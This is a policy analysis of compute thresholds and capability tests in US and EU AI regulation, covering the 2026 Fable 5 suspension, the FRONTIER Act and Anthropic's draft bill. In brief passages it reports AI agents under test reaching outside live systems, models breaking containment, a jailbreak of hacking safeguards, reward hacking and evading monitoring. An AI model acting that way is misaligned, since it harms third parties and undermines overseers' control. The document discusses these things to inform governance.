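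### Whether compute still predicts ability

Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, although he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had, although algorithms had also improved quickly. The thresholds of 2023 come from the end of that period, when the largest models were usually also the best.

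Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP to pre-train GPT-5. But according to Transformer, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Ranking the two models by pre-training compute would therefore have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, the more capable model.

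Progress sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this kind of reasoning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning and models began to use more compute when answering questions, and the index can't separate the effects of these changes.

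#### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's investigators had better evidence on causes because they spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. They published their findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's own capability index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration.

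METR ruled out only an increase in the growth rate of compute as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's compute could still have grown at its old rate and contributed as much as before. Suppose that compute and better methods had each produced half of the earlier progress. If compute kept adding the same amount each year while total progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate, compute's share would fall to 0.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 26%. The compute figure would still be informative, but it would leave out roughly three quarters of what determined the improvement instead of half.

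Outsiders cannot check the finding in detail, because Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish acknowledged this and said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but it poses a difficulty for regulators, because companies least want to share the information that would best explain how much capability they get from their compute.

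#### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's data also show rapid change, though they are weaker evidence about compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Going from there to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the faster rate leaves much less time to plan safety tests.

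Loss can fall faster without compute becoming less important. The chart plots loss against release date, so readers cannot use it to calculate how much each model gained from additional compute. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and a smaller part to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues similarly in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of research at once and used chips it had accumulated in the meantime.

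On this account, part of the sudden improvement was a delayed return to larger runs, and a regulator notified of those runs would have had some warning. The measurements may also contain an error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test data were limited. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

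Anthropic's disclosure is the most direct evidence that a threshold can miss leading models, and METR's report suggests that better methods are widening the gap. The loss data mainly show that the pace of progress can change abruptly. A forecast based on last year's relation between compute and ability may therefore be badly wrong even if the developer estimates its compute exactly.

### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

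Researchers express algorithmic efficiency as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. Their estimate was that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. If a result takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes:

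C = C₀ ÷ r^t

For a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the time until 10^25 is enough is:

t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

After about 15 months, a developer could therefore match a model trained at the American threshold with a training run at the European threshold. Other estimates of the rate give very different times.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
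|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues' assumption | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| A high estimate, for catching up with leading models | 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The older figure of 2.8 is very uncertain. It comes from an estimate that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a 64-fold to 1.5-fold fall each year.

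*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, gives the highest rate, based on comparing leading models with later ones that equalled them. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. This is a good reason not to use 60× per year as the rate of progress among the most efficient developers. But the higher rate could be more relevant if a regulator wants to know how quickly other companies can reproduce an ability that an inefficient developer has reached.

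Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, a developer could have produced an equally good model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by about April 2025, several months before the EU's duties began. At the same rate, the threshold in Biden's October 2023 order would have had to fall from 10^26 to about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026 to cover the same level of ability. That much compute would cost about $270,000 at 2024 rental prices.

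This is a rough extrapolation. The rate describes average performance across benchmarks, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability might fall faster or slower than that. A technique that saves compute in a huge run may also be less effective in a small one.

#### Consequences for limits on training

A fall in the compute needed is more serious for a ban than for a reporting rule, because under a ban inspectors have to find every forbidden run. According to the LessWrong user backslashN, Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, assuming that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. Publishing those advances becomes dangerous if smaller, unmonitored clusters can use them too. Another LessWrong user added that secret projects would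 be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient. A developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and governments could find a cluster that large. This is a fair answer for now, but another year of sixfold progress would lower the requirement to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could do that run in 90 days on about 5,500 H100s, which could fit in an ordinary data centre.

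### The earlier critics and the replies

Researchers had warned about these problems well before Anthropic's disclosure. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then a research leader at the AI company Cohere, argued that thresholds, as governments had designed them, were short-sighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She wrote that the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She recommended thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

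Part of her evidence was that small new models had overtaken much larger old ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in compute was only about fivefold, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The formula gives roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Comparing parameters alone therefore makes compute look like a worse guide than it is. Still, Meta produced a better model with about a fifth of the compute less than a year after Falcon.

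Defenders of thresholds reply that efficiency helps the largest developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better methods let more companies reach an existing level of performance, and also let the companies with the most compute go further than before. The largest developers should therefore usually be the first to discover a new dangerous ability. A regulator that knows about their runs can study the ability and prepare defences while the ability is still rare. This is a strong argument for watching the biggest runs, but it assumes that the biggest developers also have the best methods. If one company is several times more efficient than its rivals, a model below the threshold could be the first with a new ability.

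#### Reinforcement learning and other later training

Critics have also pointed to gains that come after pre-training. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for achieving them, including fine-tuning and teaching models to use tools. They found that most of the techniques improved performance on the relevant benchmark more than using five times the training compute would have, and some more than using twenty times would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On the relevant tasks, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI returned to the subject in *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* (2025), after reasoning models had changed how developers used their compute.

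The usual response is to count post-training compute toward the threshold, as the EU and California do. This works when reinforcement learning uses enough compute to push the total over the threshold, but not when a small amount of further training produces a large improvement. Adding up the stages also treats an operation in pre-training as equal to one in reinforcement learning, although Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that some kinds of later training improve ability far more per operation. McCandlish's clarification shows the limits of this approach, since Anthropic's totals stayed below 10^26 operations even with post-training included.

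#### Distillation and synthetic data

A developer can also use distillation to transfer ability from a large model to a smaller one, and the EU does not count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. Anthropic may have done this for some of its leading models. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos 5, a larger model. If he is right, the threshold would not have covered Opus 4.8 but could have covered Mythos 5, which had to be trained first.

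Whether strong small models depend on stronger large ones matters for judging how badly thresholds have failed. If they do, a notice about the parent model gives a regulator early warning of the whole family. The regulator could ask the developer which smaller models it plans to derive from the parent, and test them together. If Anthropic instead reached the frontier with small runs from the outset, the regulator would have no such notice. The disclosure does not show which happened.

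Synthetic data raises a similar problem. The EU counts the compute used to generate it if the developer keeps the data private, but two developers could use the same number of operations to produce data of very different quality.

#### Compute spent when a model is in use

A reasoning model can do better by generating a long chain of intermediate steps, or by making many attempts and choosing the best one. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters that answers a question in 1,000 tokens therefore uses:

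2 × (100 × 10^9) × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

If it makes 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 10,000 times as much. The model may now solve a problem that it would otherwise have failed, but no threshold for training compute can reflect this, because the model's weights and training compute stay the same.

Evaluators can account for the compute used to run a model by testing the finished model with plenty of compute. This is harder to account for in a notice filed before training, because the developer may not know how much compute customers will use on each task. Intensive use still leaves one possibility for control, since someone who steals a model needs many chips to run it that way. But a single person with a difficult problem may need little hardware to get a dangerous result.

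#### Replacing compute with loss

Pachocki would address some of these criticisms by having companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, considered loss a much better basis for pacing than compute because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. A more efficient pre-training method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same.

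But a limit based on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pre-training might encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores by unwanted means, so the limit could make some risks worse. He prefers a combination of capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. A regulator would learn more from most of these than from compute, but few can provide information about a particular model before its training starts.

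### Where to set the number

The evidence could justify either raising or lowering the thresholds, depending on which models lawmakers want to cover. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise as developers build larger ones. Much of the disagreement over the right number comes from this difference in aims.

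In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, which they expected to cover 10 to 20 models. That would have let the AI Office concentrate its staff on a manageable group. With hindsight, the advice looks risky, because most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the strongest, would have fallen below the new threshold, and the Commission would have had to designate them individually.

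Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a threshold at that level on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the rules would be expensive for smaller firms and independent developers. Well-funded companies could absorb the cost more easily, so rules meant for the most advanced systems might protect those companies from competition.

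Sacks has a point about fixed costs. Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and should cost less now, so the threshold covers companies far smaller than Anthropic or Google. A safety programme that is a minor expense for a large company could cost a smaller one as much as the training. But limiting the rules to "large developers" meets much of the objection, if the law defines the term sensibly. California's revenue test, for example, already exempts smaller companies from the safety framework and the regular risk summaries. The objection is also weaker against requiring a short notice than against requiring audits or elaborate security.

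EconoTimes adds that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so the proposed threshold of 10^25 is 100 times too low to single them out. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that several leading Claude models used less than a tenth of that amount, although a few of the largest models may well use 10^27. The proposed threshold is much closer to the compute used for those Claude models than Sacks's argument implies, and a threshold close to 10^27 would miss them by a wide margin.

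#### Fixed and relative thresholds

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast this number for thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, and compared these with a relative threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far.

| Threshold | Forecast number of models |
|---|---|
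| 10^25 FLOP | 103–306 in total by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45–148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The ranges for the fixed thresholds are 90% confidence intervals, and the figures for the relative threshold are median forecasts. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above the fixed thresholds to grow each year, so raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would have kept the total between 10 and 20 only for a while. The forecasts could be too high if other companies follow Anthropic in getting better results from smaller runs.

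A relative threshold gives a regulator a steadier workload, but it can exempt the wrong models. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pre-training run, which it has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27. That would raise the threshold to 1.5 × 10^26, and a new model equal to most of the Claude models of 2026 would no longer need a notice, though it would be no safer than before. One wasteful run by any company would have the same effect.

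Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run would also reduce the certainty that makes compute attractive. A developer can compare its plans with a fixed number, but it can't know whether it has passed a tenth of the largest run if its competitors keep their totals secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a new number each year, based on the notices it receives. Companies would then know the threshold before they committed their chips, and the regulator could decline to raise it if smaller models had become dangerous.

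A low threshold for notices, with heavier duties depending on later tests, would fit the evidence better than a single threshold for everything. At 10^25, a regulator would probably still hear of most leading models, and developers of many harmless ones would only have to file a short form. The threshold would need regular review, because after another 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate, developers could reproduce today's 10^25 models with 10^24. Lowering the threshold that far would cover many more developers, including some universities, and would make the burden Sacks describes much harder to dismiss.

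### Forecasting the run and forecasting the model

Training compute is no harder to know in advance for these models, because the two standard formulas work as well for an efficient model as for a wasteful one. The estimates that proved wrong came from outsiders who had to guess the inputs. A notice from the company would have corrected them before training began.

Total training compute has become a weaker predictor of a model's capabilities. In 2023, a planned run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have been larger than almost any before it, and a regulator could reasonably have expected it to produce one of the world's most capable models. In 2026, a run of that size could produce a mediocre model if the developer was inefficient, or one that advanced the frontier. The regulator would still know roughly when training would end and how many chips it would occupy, and could arrange security and testing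 accordingly. To judge the model's likely capabilities, it would also need to know how good the developer's methods were, and Anthropic redacted much of that information from METR's report.

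## US testing of finished models in 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, adopted in June 2026, selects models by testing their hacking ability instead of counting the compute used to train them. It can therefore cover an efficient model that falls below every compute threshold. But nobody can run these tests until the model has been trained, and events that summer showed how little time this can leave.

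### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. The order asks developers to cooperate, whereas Biden's 2023 order required them to report their plans.

Section 3 gave the Treasury Department 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Treasury had to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Mondaq, the NSA director decides whether a model has reached that level after consulting other national security officials.

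The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers find out whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a rejected draft from May would have given the government 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for defining covered models, and the agencies finalised the framework that month.

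The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer can therefore refuse access and release its model anyway.

Even with full cooperation, 30 days is short if the government begins preparing only when the model arrives. Evaluators who needed four weeks to set up their tests would have two days left to run them. They can reuse benchmarks from one model to the next, but they still have to arrange secure access and find experts. The timing also depends on release, so a company that uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it can wait until the sixth month to offer it to the government.

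### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and more than seven weeks before the deadline for defining covered models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a more tightly controlled model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the cutoff applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The Commerce Department's order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check who was a foreign national, so it disabled both models for every customer.

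The department used its power over exports, which lets it restrict who may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The government cited national security and a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that affected Fable 5's protections against misuse for hacking. Anthropic disputed this, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Restricting access by nationality was poorly suited to the problem, because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can.

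A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

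Researchers from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had meanwhile tested both the old and the new safeguards. They found them "extraordinarily strong", according to an Anthropic statement reported by The Free Press Journal. If Anthropic's account of the findings is accurate, running the same tests before 9 June might have made the suspension unnecessary. The controls lasted 18 days, so the testing could have fitted into the 30 days the new order allows.

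Officials could have learned from a notice of the training run, months earlier, that they would need testers in early June. The notice would not have revealed a jailbreak, because testers need the finished model and its safeguards to find one. Acting late meant withdrawing a product customers had already begun to use. Mowshowitz argues that the improvised suspension permanently damaged relations with American allies and trust in American technology. It is too soon to call the damage permanent, but foreign customers now know they can lose access to a model overnight.

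Anthropic could at least switch Fable 5 off, because it had kept the weights private. If it had published them on 9 June, an order three days later would have achieved little. A restricted first release, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, also makes late action less disruptive, because fewer people depend on the model when someone finds a problem.

### Harm during testing

Testing before release can also come too late. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached other organisations' live systems. The harm occurred while testers were still finding out what the agents could do, so a rule triggered by their results could not have prevented it.

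Precautions against such accidents have to be ready before the first test. Testers need an environment that is properly cut off from the internet, and someone has to watch the agent and be able to stop it. The developer can plan this while the model is still in training. A government that knew about the training run could ask to see the plans and require stricter isolation for a model likely to be better at hacking than its predecessors.

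### What capability triggers catch and miss

The main advantage of a capability trigger is that it measures what the government is worried about. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so American laws based on that figure miss them. A hacking test gives the same result whether a model's ability came from a huge pre-training run, clever reinforcement learning or distillation from a larger model, so nobody has to decide which operations count. A mediocre model also won't set off the trigger, however much compute its developer used.

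Better training methods make a compute threshold obsolete, but not a capability threshold. If developers learn to produce the same hacking ability with a sixth of the compute, the model is just as dangerous and the test still detects that ability. Evaluators do have to replace benchmarks that become too easy, but they can see this happening in the scores.

This kind of trigger covers only the abilities chosen for testing. The order's benchmarks concern cyber capabilities, so a model that was very helpful for making biological weapons but poor at hacking would not qualify. Classifying the benchmarks makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail them, but it also prevents companies from knowing the threshold when they plan. Before training, a company can estimate its compute fairly closely, but it can only guess whether the finished model will be covered.

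Test results also depend on how much compute the evaluators allow, as Britain's AISI reported in 2026. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task in 1% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − 0.99^n

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
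| 500 | 99% |

An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would probably report that the model could not do the task, even though an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed. In hacking, the attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked.

A statement that a model falls below a capability threshold therefore means little unless it includes the test's compute budget. The government could base that budget on what a well-funded attacker could spend. But the test result changes as computation becomes cheaper and people build better software around the model, so the government would have to repeat the tests after release.

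### The FRONTIER Act

Participation is voluntary for developers under Executive Order 14409, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would make federal oversight compulsory. It would override the main state laws on frontier models and impose federal duties instead. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records that the bill went to House committees on 23 July.

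The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer once it "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. California's SB 53 also counts the compute a developer intends to use, but the definition in the federal bill does not. A company could therefore argue that it has not begun to train a frontier model until the total passes 10^26, when the run may be nearly over.

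Most of the duties also depend on a developer's revenue and spending. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. Very large ones must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which assesses their safety measures and reports to the department at least every six months.

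Registration comes closest to advance notice. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. New York's law has the same gap. The verification organisation would know more, because it can ask for any records it reasonably needs, including training plans, but the bill does not require it to pass those plans on.

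A company that first qualifies as large by starting a training run has 90 days to register and publish its framework, or longer if the bill has only recently become law. A cluster at the reporting threshold in Biden's order could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, before that deadline.

The bill is stronger on theft. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, whether or not it caused harm. California requires a report only if the theft leads to injury, death or catastrophe. But a thief could take a checkpoint before the training run reached 10^26 operations, and the developer might then argue that the checkpoint was not yet a frontier model.

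The most serious flaw is that the threshold could only rise, even though a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review it at least every two years and take improvements in algorithms into account. As training methods improve, developers could match a model at the threshold with far fewer operations by the next review. The Under Secretary would have to leave the new model uncovered, although the same section requires a threshold that includes dangerous models.

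#### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could request an expedited hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

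Since the power extends to development, the secretary could conceivably stop a training run. A compute estimate would not be enough evidence, but a test of a checkpoint might be. The bill uses a risk test to decide when to stop a model, but the power applies only to frontier models, which must meet a compute threshold. The secretary could not use this power to stop an efficient model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if tests showed that it was extremely dangerous.

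### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters the draft represented the proposals in Anthropic's June policy framework.

In that framework, Anthropic (2026) combined its 10^25 threshold with a financial test. A covered developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending option brings in a start-up that has raised billions but sells almost nothing. The FRONTIER Act would leave such a start-up out of its higher tiers. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

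| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 FLOP in the June framework |
| Notice of a planned run | None | None in the framework |
| Protection of weights during training | Part of the developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum rules | Required security programme for the whole development environment |
| Internal use | Risk summaries to the government, normally every three months | Public risk reports every six months, which include internal models if they are substantially riskier |
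| Release | Public report before or at release | Public system card at release |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The draft would require safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models and reports of critical safety incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The government would not learn about a planned training run through any of these requirements.

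Most of the criticism concerned the power to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft also did not require evaluators to be licensed, so they might compete for customers by offering the easiest assessments.

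Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared this power with urgent court orders against workplace and chemical hazards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will rewrite the bill's section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

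Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes comments from Charlie Bullock, who had earlier defended the legality of the federal reporting rule. Bullock thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's rulemaking power, though he allowed that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit both powers because they distrust the executive branch. The Fable 5 suspension gives that distrust some basis, but the FRONTIER Act handles the problem better. It lets officials act first when delay could cause irreversible harm, and it guards against abuse with short time limits, a hearing and judicial review.

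Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would let the government stop a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it. It improves on that bill in other respects. Hashim says it has good rules on companies' security and credits its provisions on containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. For example, a developer would have to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems. Both proposals require reports of some losses of control that cause less harm than the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, so Mowshowitz is too pessimistic about reporting when he complains that the hack of Hugging Face would not have triggered anything. The threshold for stopping a model also covers harm it might do, so a minor incident could be evidence of a much larger risk. But the government would have to prove that the larger harm was imminent.

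### A compute notice followed by a capability test

Congress could add advance notice to the FRONTIER Act with a small change. The bill would already require large developers to renew their disclosure statement by the date of any material change to its contents. If the statement also listed planned training runs above a threshold, a company would have to update it whenever it planned another. The bill would also have to cover companies planning their first such run, and the department would have to keep the plans confidential.

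The government would use the compute figure to decide when to start work, and the test results to decide what to do about the finished model. Suppose a company commits its chips on 1 February to a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, starts on 15 February, finishes pre-training in mid-May and completes post-training in mid-July. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the government would receive notice on 1 February. Officials could spend the next two weeks checking how the weights are protected. By May they could have agreed on access, tried some tests on a checkpoint and inspected the environment where the agents would run.

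In mid-July the evaluators would test the finished model, using a compute budget they had set in advance. If it was no better at dangerous tasks than models already in use, the government could drop the heavier duties and the company could release it. A strong result on those tasks would justify the full 30 days of access and better safeguards, or an emergency order in an extreme case. Under the current voluntary framework, officials might not hear of the model until July, five and a half months after the company committed the chips.

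Testing only models above the compute threshold would repeat the FRONTIER Act's mistake. The government would need to be able to test any model it had reason to think dangerous, including one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have less warning of such a model but could still catch it by testing before release. The NSA's designation of covered models already does not depend on compute, so it could be used alongside a compute threshold.

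A compulsory notice would not turn the system into licensing either, because the company could start its run on 15 February without waiting for a reply, and the government would need evidence from the model before restricting it. So the objection to permits raised in Trump's order does not apply to the notice itself, although Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the notice compulsory and lasting.

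## Measuring a company's whole compute use

Some proposals would have regulators track a developer's total effort, measured in money or chip time, instead of predicting the size of one training run. Advance notice of a run is useful only if the company plans a large one. A company that trains one model continuously, or makes progress through many small runs, may never use enough chips at one time to pass a threshold, and an efficient company may not need to. All of these companies still have to pay for chips and researchers before they have a new model.

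Suppose a company carries out 20 training runs in a year, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP. None reaches the EU's threshold, but together they use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the engineers can apply what they learn from each run to the next. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers can keep much of their work out of oversight if regulators count only the end-to-end training run and leave out discarded attempts. The EU's guidelines exclude failed experiments, which a record of the whole company's compute would include.

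Caputo (2025) argues that monitoring individual training runs made sense while progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, but sees growing evidence that this period is ending. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and AI-run experiments now also use a great deal of compute, and a regulator that looks only for one big run could miss much of this compute.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

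*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office. The paper's sample legal text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so a company that spent billions only on software for one narrow purpose would not be covered.

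This trigger applies early because it includes what a company "plans to spend". A new company with a research budget of $1.2 billion for 2027 would come under the law on 1 January, even if it had not chosen an architecture or reserved chips for a run. California's SB 53 would not cover the same company until it started its first run above 10^26 operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute will become harder to define as methods change. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, lawmakers have to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a developer uses a model covered by the law to discover a better architecture, then trains a much smaller model with that architecture, lawmakers have to decide whether the smaller model is covered too. Two states could answer differently, leaving the developer with legal duties for a model in one state and none in the other.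 A spending trigger avoids these questions because the company's duties don't depend on where one model ends and another begins.

Some risks have little to do with the size of any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A developer might run hundreds of small models together as one system, which could be more dangerous than a single large model trained with more compute.

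The paper takes no position on how strict the duties should be. Companies might only have to disclose their riskiest activities, or they might also have to adopt risk-management rules, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors. The strictest option is supervision like that of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and constant inspections.

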